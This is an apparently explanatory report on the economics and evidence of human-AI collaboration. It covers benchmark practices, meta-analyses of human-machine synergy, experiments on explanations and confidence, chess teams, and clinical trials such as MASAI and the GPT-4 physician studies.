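*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* estimates these costs for 420 visual tasks, using experiments on image-recognition models and a survey of 3,778 people familiar with the work. The experiments show diminishing returns. Moving from a small system to a medium one, with four times as much data and a model 20 times as large, raised the share of work that the software could take over from 80% to 91% on a task with two categories, and from 35% to 75% on a task with 500 categories.

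If each firm builds its own systems, automation is the cheapest choice for work that accounts for only 10.8% of the pay for visual work that software could in principle do. Partial automation makes up 8.4 percentage points of this and full automation 2.4. If one system served the whole US economy, the total would rise to 99.6%, with full automation making up 95.8 points.

The paper concludes that partial automation is often the long-run outcome, but its figures support this only if firms cannot share systems widely. AI companies already sell the same general models to customers in many industries, which brings the economy closer to wide sharing, though firms still pay to adapt the models to their own work. Partial automation may also leave people with very little to do. When firms in the same narrow industry group share a system and full automation is still too expensive, the software does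 an average of 93.4% of the visual work.

The model also makes partial automation look cheaper than it may be. It assumes that people do only the work the software leaves, and that their working time falls in proportion to the uncertainty the software removes. It leaves out the time people spend checking the software's answers and the mistakes they make by trusting them. The estimates cover only computer vision, which accounts for less than 4% of US labour costs even if firms automate all of this work that is worth automating. They also exclude any benefit from software that is more accurate than people, which would strengthen the case for full automation.

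### Why benchmarks test AI alone

AI researchers also have reasons to leave people out. Kulveit and colleagues observe that researchers usually consider a problem solved when a system working by itself beats a human baseline. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab traces this habit partly to the Turing test. If the goal is a machine that can pass for a person, a machine that needs a person's help hasn't met it. But computing has an equally strong tradition, which includes Licklider, of building tools that extend human abilities, so the Turing test cannot be the whole explanation.

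Time and money are probably more important. A study with people needs ethical approval, recruitment and payment, while a researcher can run an automated test overnight. As an example of the scale of automated testing, Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that one research project, Pythia, released 2,464 saved versions of its models for others to study. In the programming experiment by Luo and colleagues, the AI-assisted tasks took 45 participants about 70 hours in total. Repeating them for every Pythia version would take more than 170,000 hours.

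Automated tests can also be expensive, and testing many saved versions of a model can cost more than training it. But Hugging Face also reports that researchers cut the computing for one large set of benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. If researchers cut the number of human participants that much, they would usually have too few left to rank the models.

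People also make results harder to reproduce. They differ in skill and motivation, and they cannot forget a task before trying it again with another model. Many machine-learning teams have little training in designing experiments to handle these problems. Meanwhile, benchmark scores bring attention. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls them the field's "preferred currency" in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, although she thinks they rarely predict what a model can do in the real world.

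The incentives to leave people out matter more if the models that work best alone are not the best partners. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven work tasks. Each AI model either did the task itself or wrote advice for a weaker model that then did it. The model that was best at doing the tasks lost as an adviser on five of the seven. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no advice. This suggests that doing a task and advising on it are different abilities, but the workers receiving the advice and the judges were all language models. People may ignore bad advice that a weak model would follow, or fail to use good advice.

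Two position papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading AI conference, argue that the field should change. In 2025, Haupt and Brynjolfsson called for more "centaur evaluations", their tests of people and AI working together. They argue that these tests would steer developers towards helping people and would measure qualities such as helpfulness directly. They also argue that the tests would be harder and more realistic than existing benchmarks, many of which soon become too easy for models. Haupt is blunter on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's website: "We self-inflict automation on our society unnecessarily." To keep costs down, the lab suggests recruiting participants online, comparing models among a product's existing users, and holding competitions for human-AI teams.

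Kulveit and colleagues made a similar case in 2026 and answered several objections. They argued that researchers could reduce costs by sharing platforms and participants, and by keeping full human studies for systems close to release. This answers the Pythia calculation fairly well, since nobody needs to test every saved version with people. To make results reproducible, they recommended having each participant work under several conditions and using large enough samples. They also suggested treating variation between people as part of the test, because a good assistant should adapt to its user. They conceded that some people are much better than others at working with AI, and that researchers first need a way to measure this skill.

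Others object that studying collaboration isn't real AI research, or that specialists in human-computer interaction already do it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that getting a model to ask useful questions, express uncertainty and adapt to a person's goals is a technical problem in machine learning. They still want tests of AI alone, which driverless cars, for example, need. They also point out that developers already test human-AI teams when they check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Developers evidently accept the cost and noise of such tests when they care enough about the result.

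Both papers assume that different benchmarks would change what developers build, and that this would change how firms use AI. The effect on developers is plausible because researchers compete for high scores. The effect on firms is less certain, since they would still face the same wages and taxes and could use a more helpful model to replace people anyway. A developer could also raise a human-AI team's score by building a model that does more of the work alone, so a leaderboard meant to reward models for making people more useful would also need to show how the AI scores without a person.

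## Laboratory experiments comparing people, machines and both together

Most benchmarks test AI alone, but researchers have run more than a hundred experiments that score people, machines and the two together on the same task. On average, the team does better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Results vary widely.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

The largest collection of such experiments is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which statistically combines the results of many studies. They searched for work published between January 2020 and June 2023, found 5,126 papers, and kept the 74 that reported scores for people, machines and both together in enough detail. These papers describe 106 experiments. Many tested several versions of a system, so they provide 370 effect sizes, each expressing one comparison as Hedges' g.

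Human-machine teams did much better than people alone, with an average effect size (g) of 0.64, but worse than the better of the person and the machine working alone, with an average of −0.23. If only performance on the measured task mattered, using the stronger of the two alone would have been better in the typical experiment.

| Comparisons | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
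|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In decision tasks, people chose among fixed options or gave a number. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks is not statistically significant, because its confidence interval includes zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need insight with routine parts that a machine can fill in, so the person and the machine can divide the work. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the machine each produced a complete answer, and the person then chose between them.

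Grouping the experiments by whether the person or the AI did better alone shows a larger difference. When the AI was better, teams scored 0.74 above the person and 0.54 below the AI, as would happen if people moved part of the way towards good advice. When the person was better, even a weaker machine helped. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. A simpler possible explanation is that a weaker machine leaves people more errors to correct and fewer right answers to spoil. The experiments cannot show which explanation is right, because the tasks in the two groups also differ in many other ways.

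Despite the negative average, the team was more accurate than the better of the person or the machine alone in 140 (44%) of the 315 decision-task comparisons that measured accuracy. Nearly all the variation in the results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular system.

Researchers may be more likely to publish experiments in which AI helps people. Vaccaro and colleagues found statistical signs of this for augmentation but not for synergy, so the augmentation figure of 0.64 may be too high. The synergy figure may be slightly too low because the team is compared with whichever scored higher, the person or the machine, and when the two are about equally good, luck partly determines which one that is.

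### Three experiments that divided the work in advance

A person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the machine beforehand. Their average synergy was 0.22, but this comes from four effect sizes, so the true figure could easily be negative and the experiments are more informative individually.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
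|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing physiotherapy patients | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| Classifying images | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Summarising posts (quality out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

In the first experiment, therapists commented on the features that the AI had measured in a patient, and the AI used their comments to produce the assessment. The second used deferral: the AI estimated how confident a person would be about each image and passed on the images where that estimate was higher than its own confidence. Both teams achieved synergy even though the AI was better than the person, a situation in which most teams in the review failed to do so. Neither experiment had a person review a finished answer from the machine. In the summarising experiment, a person edited the AI's draft, which is close to ordinary review, and the result was worse than the person's own writing.

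### Fake hotel reviews and pictures of birds

Two tasks are commonly used to illustrate when teams succeed. In one, detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the team 69%. In the other, identifying birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Thomas Malone, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, says that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing whether to trust themselves or the AI.

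Both tasks come from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), and the original experiment complicates this explanation. The 225 participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and earned $2 for about 15 minutes. Each classified 30 items. The experimenters wrote the answers themselves and presented them as an AI's. They included one error on the 20 ordinary items and seven on the other ten, which were of two difficult types, such as very short reviews or two similar species of woodpecker. They told participants that the AI was 90% accurate.

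One group worked alone, a second saw the AI's answers, and a third saw the answers plus a warning on the difficult items, for example that the AI was only 20% accurate on that type. The well-known team scores of 69% and 90% match the third group, a detail that MIT Sloan's account leaves out. People who saw only the AI's answers did not do significantly better than people working alone on either task. They did worse on the woodpeckers because they accepted wrong answers about birds that people working alone could tell apart, but the warnings corrected this.

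Cabrera and colleagues also tested a third task, classifying satellite images. People alone were right about 90% of the time, far more often than the AI, but neither the AI's answers nor the warnings significantly improved their overall score. People who outperform an AI therefore don't always do even better when they work with it. These participants already noticed most of the AI's errors without help, so they had little room to improve.

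A lack of skill also doesn't fully explain the failure on hotel reviews. A review is either genuine or fake, so anyone who knows that the AI is usually wrong about a certain type can choose the opposite answer. Following the AI on the ordinary reviews and reversing it on the difficult ones would have given 26 right answers out of 30, or 87%, without reading any of them. The warnings gave participants enough information to do this, but participants didn't work out the strategy. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people did not know what to do once they learned that the AI was probably wrong.

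### Experiments with newer AI

The AI in the 2024 meta-analysis is now old. The newest experiments date from the first half of 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, and many of the systems were simple statistical models. Average synergy rose from −0.56 for studies published in 2020 to −0.47 for 2021, 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people oversee AI, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 show no overall effect in either direction. The rise might have happened because more capable AI made teams work better, or because researchers started to choose tasks and designs with synergy in mind.

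The improvement did not continue in *AutoAnalysis*, the 2026 successor by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first review. Average augmentation was 0.53. Average synergy was −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18) among the few comparisons that included a score for the AI alone. Both measures were higher in studies that divided the work between people and AI. This supports what the three earlier experiments suggested, although those studies may also differ in other ways.

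AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data for *AutoAnalysis*. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which would reveal frequent errors but not rare ones. The review also includes only peer-reviewed papers. Peer review often takes a year or more, so most of the models in these papers are probably well behind the best models of late 2026.

Newer models still make different mistakes from people. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gave 416 online raters and two recent language models 3,957 questions of the kind that arise when supervising AI, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. Groups of three raters voting together were right 62.5% of the time, and a Claude Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. Someone who always knew whether to believe the group or the model would have scored 78.0%.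 Pairing the raters with either model also offered more potential than pairing the two models with each other.

Almost none of this potential led to better answers. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings, with several rules for choosing between the human and the machine answer. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average score was 0.3 percentage points below that of the human or machine alone, whichever was better. The conditions favoured synergy, because Shi and colleagues had selected datasets on which a test model scored below 70%. People and machines were about equally accurate and made different errors, but their stated confidence did not reliably show who was right.

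Experiments that score each piece of creative work separately may miss a loss of variety across the pieces. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies and found that people who create with AI produce slightly more similar work. Each story or design can be better than its author would have managed alone, even as the collection becomes less varied.

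### An inventory game in which the team won

A classroom experiment from February 2026 did find synergy. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 participants play a computer game in which they ordered stock for a shop. The products and their sales histories came from the clothing company H&M. Players lost sales if they ordered too little and paid for storage if they ordered too much. Deliveries could take longer than promised, and some never arrived.

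A standard formula from operations research recommended an order in each period. A language model received this recommendation, the product description and the date, and gave its own recommendation with a written explanation. The score is profit as a share of what a shop would earn if it met all demand with no stock left over.

| Who decides | Score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
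| Language model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| Person, advised by both | 0.534 |
| Language model, with occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |

The person with both advisers scored about 10% more than the better of the two baselines, which were the person with the formula and the language model with the formula. Neither the person nor the language model was tested alone. The formula did badly by itself, so its advice could have held people back as well as helped them. Baek and colleagues chose this baseline because many companies already work this way. The result is therefore a good guide to whether such a company should add a language model, but weaker evidence of synergy in the strict sense.

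People helped mainly by noticing things the model sometimes missed. The formula counted lost deliveries as still on their way, and the model often accepted the formula's recommendation. Participants realised that the stock wasn't coming and ordered more. They also reacted to sudden changes in demand and ordered fewer blazers in summer. The model could do all this reasoning too, but it failed at different moments from the participants.

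The benefit depended on giving people the final decision. When they could only write advice to the model every four periods, the score was no better than the model's score alone. Baek and colleagues caution that a better way of giving guidance, or a stronger model, could change this.

A team average above both baselines does not prove that any individual gained from teamwork. Weak players could copy the model while strong players ignored it, which would raise the average without anyone beating both their own unaided score and the model's. Nobody played the same product both ways, so the researchers could not check this directly. They proved a minimum instead:

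share who gain ≥ max over t of [Fₐ(t) − F_b(t)]

Fₐ(t) is the share of people for whom the better of their own score and the model's is at most t, and F_b(t) is the share whose team score is at most t. Suppose that 70% of people could reach at most 0.5 without teamwork, but only 40% of team scores are 0.5 or lower. Then at least 30% of people must have risen above 0.5 because of teamwork. This minimum share was 60% for one product and 30% and 36% for the other two. The model was especially strong on the product with the 30% minimum, where the average individual gain was slightly negative, though not significantly so.

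The experiment also left out a plausible machine-only alternative, in which the language model forecasts demand and the formula calculates the order. In the researchers' larger automated tests, this arrangement did better than their baseline whenever delivery times were fixed. A company would want to include it in the comparison before concluding that it needs a person.

### Explanations, confidence scores and answering first

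People often trust the machine in the wrong cases, and the most popular remedy is to have the AI explain its answer. In the 2024 meta-analysis, average synergy was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Guo and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and others in which explanations did not reliably improve team performance, even though the person and the AI were about equally accurate. In *AutoAnalysis*, explanations were associated with greater augmentation. This is compatible with the other results, because people who follow a strong machine more closely can improve on their own scores without outperforming the machine.

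An explanation helps a team achieve synergy only if it makes wrong answers look less convincing than right ones. Many explanations make both more convincing. The reviewer then overturns fewer right answers but also corrects fewer errors, and the two effects can cancel out.

Shi and colleagues observed this pattern when they showed raters three possible answers from the AI, each with a short justification. They shuffled the answers and hid the AI's confidence so that raters would not simply pick the top-ranked one. Raters' accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points on questions the AI got right on its own, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions it got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the raters were much less useful as a check on the AI. On two of the datasets, when the AI's top-ranked answer was wrong and another of its suggestions was right, raters who chose from the list found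 the right one only 11% and 16% of the time. Shi and colleagues did not design these comparisons to prove that the assistance caused the changes.

Explanations may work better if people can learn to recognise bad ones. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Average synergy was −0.31 with explanations but no feedback, and 0.30 with both, although the interval for the second figure runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, and only 24 effect sizes combine it with explanations, so the idea is promising but still needs a direct test. Feedback would also be hard to provide in jobs where the right answer becomes known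 months later or never.

Showing people the AI's confidence has had similar results. Average synergy in the 2024 meta-analysis was −0.12 when people saw how confident the AI was and −0.29 when they did not, again not a significant difference. A confidence score helps only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. For the Claude model that Shi and colleagues tested, a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time. That is better than chance, but it leaves many confident errors, which better calibration doesn't necessarily expose.

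The third remedy is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this approach, which they called cognitive forcing, in 2021. Some participants had to give their own answer first, others had to wait for the AI's advice, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. If a company lets its staff choose their own software, they may avoid the version that works best.

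Answering before seeing the machine's advice can also lead people to rely on it too little, because they become attached to their own answer. This may be why clinicians kept so many of their own wrong answers in some of the datasets that Campagner and colleagues analysed, all of which used this order. None of the datasets included a comparison group that saw the machine's answer immediately, so we cannot tell from them whether answering first helped or hurt. A design that reduces over-reliance makes sense where people accept too much advice, as in the hotel and bird experiments, but it could make the team perform worse where people already reject too much good advice.

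### Whether synergy lasts: the record of chess

Chess has the longest history of people and computers playing as teams. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both grandmasters could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers shortly before. The computers seem to have removed much of Kasparov's advantage, perhaps by preventing tactical mistakes he would otherwise have exploited.

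In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers, beating teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the computers, and concluded that a good process mattered more than a strong player or a strong machine. The amateurs were much weaker at chess than their programs, but they knew which positions to examine more deeply and what to do when the programs disagreed. This suggests that people don't always need to be better than a machine at a task to know when to trust it.

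Chess programs have since become far stronger than any person, and have lost many of the weaknesses that a skilled partner could correct, such as poor long-term planning. A player who overrules a leading program today will usually choose a worse move. The closest equivalent of the 2005 tournament is now correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and the international federation permits computer help. Most top-level correspondence games are now draws.

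The draws may mean that people no longer add anything to the programs, or that they still help a little but cannot affect the result, because a game without serious mistakes is probably a draw anyway. A controlled test would give the same program the same computing time with and without a person, over many games. Tournaments do not do this, so they cannot establish when synergy ended or whether it has ended completely. The record does show that a team that beats the machines of its day may not beat those of ten years later.

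How far this applies to other work depends on what the person contributes. In chess, both partners see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can improve by playing millions of games against itself. The person can contribute only better judgment about the same information, and that advantage disappears once the machine's judgment is better. A shop manager may have information the machine lacks, such as that a supplier is about to go bankrupt or that a festival is coming to town. This advantage can last even if the machine's reasoning improves greatly, but only until someone gives the machine the same information. Participants in the inventory game had almost no such private information. They mostly noticed things the model could also have detected, so their contribution may shrink as models improve.

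### What short tasks with hired participants leave out

According to Berger and colleagues, the typical study in the 2024 meta-analysis had one session, 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. Participants therefore had little chance to learn where the machine fails, which someone who uses it every day might discover within weeks. In three studies with data on each case, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow a better AI when they had useful signals about its quality. In this respect, the experiments probably underestimate what teams can achieve.

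Other features of the experiments make teams look better than they would in practice. A fifteen-minute session is too short for boredom to set in, and participants who know that an experimenter is watching may check more carefully than an employee handling the thousandth case of the month. A system could do well in every laboratory test and still fail after a year because its users have lost skill or stopped paying attention.

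Hired participants may also behave differently from professionals. Online workers gained less from AI than other participants in *AutoAnalysis*, but the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference. Hired participants' pay usually depends little on accuracy, and nobody suffers if they are wrong. They also tend to see the same information as the machine, which removes one of the main reasons for involving a person. In real work, a doctor can examine the patient and a loan officer can phone the applicant.

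Average accuracy is a poor measure of protection against rare disasters. A referee for the 2024 meta-analysis raised this objection in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, arguing that people supervise algorithms in high-stakes work mainly because of unusual cases, and that an error rate of even 0.1% can cripple a software system. Vaccaro and colleagues agree in the published version that it can be worth keeping a person who prevents rare but very harmful errors, even if the AI is better on average. The usual experiment is far too small to detect this benefit. If a machine makes a disastrous error once in 1,000 cases, 25 participants who each see 30 cases will together encounter fewer than one such error on average. Experimenters could insert disastrous errors deliberately, but if they did so often enough to measure the response, participants would learn to expect them.

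## Trials in clinics and workplaces

Trials in hospitals and companies provide some of what short laboratory experiments lack: professional participants, tasks that are part of their jobs or closely resemble them, and, in a few trials, years of patient follow-up. But most of these trials have no machine-only group, so they can show human augmentation but not synergy.

### MASAI and the second radiologist

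The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could decide which mammograms need reading by two radiologists. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading without AI. The trial did not include a group whose mammograms were read by AI alone.

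*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the software gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists knew the score but first read the images without further help. If the score was 8 or higher, they then read them with suspicious areas marked. They were instructed to recall women whose examinations were in the riskiest 1%, except for obvious false alarms. A radiologist always made the final decision.

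An interim analysis shows how well the score separated the examinations. The table covers the first 39,996 women in the AI group, except 306 whose examinations the software failed to score.

| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

Examinations that scored 10 made up 7% of the total but contained 85% of the cancers that screening found. The other 92% needed only one reading instead of two, which by itself cuts the number of readings by 46%. In the full trial, the number of readings fell by 44%.

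*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the main outcome, interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

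| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if it produced at most 20% more interval cancers than double reading. AI-supported reading met this standard, with an interval cancer rate 12% lower and a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. AI-supported reading detected significantly more cancers at screening, without a significant rise in recalls.

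It is less certain that all the extra cancers were worth finding. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates correspond to only about 11 fewer interval cancers later, with about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. Two randomly chosen groups of this size should have similar numbers of cancers, so apart from chance, the remaining 65 or so must be cancers that a later screening round would have found, or cancers that would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). Earlier detection may help patients with the first kind.

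Some details are reassuring. Most of the additional cancers were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue, and many of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. About half of the additional non-invasive cancers were of the most dangerous grade, and detections of the least dangerous grade did not increase. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

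All the reading took place at one centre, with one AI product and one make of mammography machine. In the interim analysis, 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read, so they knew which group each examination belonged to. A radiologist who knows that nobody else will check an examination may read it more carefully. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could become less careful over time, as evidence that AI is safe leads them to rely on it too much.

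Larger studies elsewhere support the same conclusion, but less strongly, because they didn't assign women at random. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, with AI, detection rose from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, and from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 in Denmark. The Danish programme also cut the reading workload by a third and reduced false alarms from 2.4% to 1.6% of women.

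ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial in which two radiologists and an AI program each read the same mammograms, came closest to testing AI alone. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI as the only reader found 2% fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. The AI-only result still depended on people, because a panel decided which of the flagged women to recall. Even so, it weakens the case that a radiologist's first reading accounts for much of the cancer detection in such systems.

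*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the main trial of an autonomous system for detecting diabetic eye damage. The trial included 900 people with diabetes. The system correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease and 90.7% of those without it, which met the targets set with the US regulator. Testing a machine alone is evidently feasible when its makers want approval for it to work that way.

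### Radiologists with a second opinion from AI

In MASAI the software changed the number of people who read each mammogram. A simpler arrangement is to show a doctor the AI's prediction without changing the rest of the job. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 professional radiologists, most of them from companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. The cases were chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford University's hospitals. The radiologists read some with only the image, some with the AI's estimated probability of each disease, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both.

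Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. They could score the AI against the same standard, so this experiment has all three baselines.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's. They also took about 4% longer per patient when they saw the predictions. Access to the clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists could therefore add to the AI's predictions, and a statistical model that combined their judgements with those predictions did better than either alone.

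The average effect was roughly zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI's advice helped the radiologists when it predicted with high confidence that a disease was absent, and made them worse when its prediction was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement, and they treated the two as independent evidence although both were based on the same X-ray.

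An invented example shows why the second mistake matters. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 30% chance of disease, while the AI's estimate is 40%. Because 40% is twice the usual rate, a radiologist who treated it as independent evidence would raise their own estimate to about 53%. But if the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow, the radiologist has already counted most of that evidence and should raise their estimate much less. Giving the AI too little weight only partly offsets this error.

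The researchers then calculated how a hospital should assign cases if it can see only the AI's prediction before choosing. It could use the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI, and each radiologist's reading was priced at $10. For one common lung finding, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The paper concludes that radiologists should mainly work "next to" AI instead of with it.

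This argument for deferral depends on the mistakes radiologists make when combining the two sources of information. If they combined them correctly, the best policy would give many more cases to a radiologist with AI. The participants saw 50 example cases beforehand but had no long period of practice, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether training would help. Nobody tested the delegated system in practice. The AI is also a 2019 model, so the exact shares are now mainly of historical interest. A better model would probably handle a larger share of cases alone.

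### Doctors with GPT-4, and what came later

Unlike X-ray software, which answers narrow questions about an image, a chatbot can discuss a whole case. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 50 US physicians worked through written cases. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and one group could also use GPT-4. The physicians scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

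Physicians would apparently have scored higher by copying GPT-4's answers than they did by consulting it. However, the score for GPT-4 alone came from researchers who had worked on their prompts and gave the model the entire case. The physicians had no training in prompting and used the chatbot however they liked. The format also favoured GPT-4, because somebody had already interviewed the patient and written down the relevant facts, which is a large part of diagnosis in practice.

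GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models are much stronger, so the 92% is out of date. The small gap between the two groups of physicians is more relevant today, because a better model can't help a doctor who asks it few questions or disregards its answer. But later trials found larger benefits, even with models from the same period.

In 2025 Goh and colleagues published a second trial, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients rather than how to diagnose them. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without, and spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the physicians who used it, so the trial showed augmentation without clear evidence of synergy. Management questions often have several defensible answers, and a model may help by reminding a doctor of considerations such as a patient's preferences, even if it doesn't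 change the main decision.

A 2025 study in Nairobi tested an AI tool with real patients rather than written cases. The clinic chain Penda Health developed the tool with OpenAI, which made the underlying model. The tool checked the patient's record while the clinician filled it in, and interrupted only when it detected a likely problem. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study found no clear difference in how patients fared, and it did not test the model working alone.

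Training doctors to use AI does not remove the risk of over-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by errors in a language model's advice. Such errors become less frequent as models improve, but doctors then have fewer chances to learn to recognize them.

### Why a new workflow can achieve more than advice

MASAI found a large benefit from AI, while Agarwal's experiment and Goh's first trial found little or none, but they measured success differently. MASAI usually compared one radiologist with AI to two without it, and would have succeeded even if the AI arrangement had only found as many cancers with less work. If a doctor has to handle the whole case anyway, AI advice saves no work and may add some, so it is worthwhile only if it improves the doctor's answers.

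MASAI's reduction in reading work also did not depend on how well each radiologist used the software's advice. If the software gave an examination a score of 4, only one radiologist read it, whatever that radiologist thought of the score. A doctor who misjudges a chatbot's reliability can lose its entire benefit, but a radiologist in MASAI who misjudged the software's reliability would still have been doing work that used to take two people.

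Another advantage was the kind of information the software supplied. Agarwal's radiologists made better decisions when the AI predicted with high confidence that disease was absent. In MASAI, about three-quarters of examinations scored 7 or lower, and radiologists found cancer in only one in 5,000 of them, compared with one in 14 of those that scored 10. Lång and colleagues expected this knowledge to affect the radiologists' judgement and designed the trial to benefit from it. Radiologists should be less inclined to recall healthy women when they know that cancer is very rare in a group, and should search harder when they know it is common.

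The radiologists were still useful as a check on the software. In the interim analysis, they recalled 189 of the 490 women in the software's highest risk category, and 136 of these had cancer. Automatically recalling the other 301 could have increased false alarms in the AI group from 617 to as many as 918.

MASAI can't show which part of its design led to the extra cancers being found. Reducing the number of readers saved work but is unlikely to have improved detection, so the AI's advice, given as scores and marks on the images, probably did. The Korean AI-STREAM study had no second reading to remove, because a single radiologist reads each mammogram, with or without AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI support raised detection in that study by 13.8%, from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women.

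Advice can therefore help, and it seems to help most when a doctor can check it quickly. A mark on an image shows the doctor something they may have missed, and a second look is often enough to tell whether the mark is right. But if a chatbot suggests an unexpected diagnosis, the doctor has to reconsider the whole case to know which of them is right. The trials reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* also show clearer benefits in detection tasks than in open-ended reasoning.

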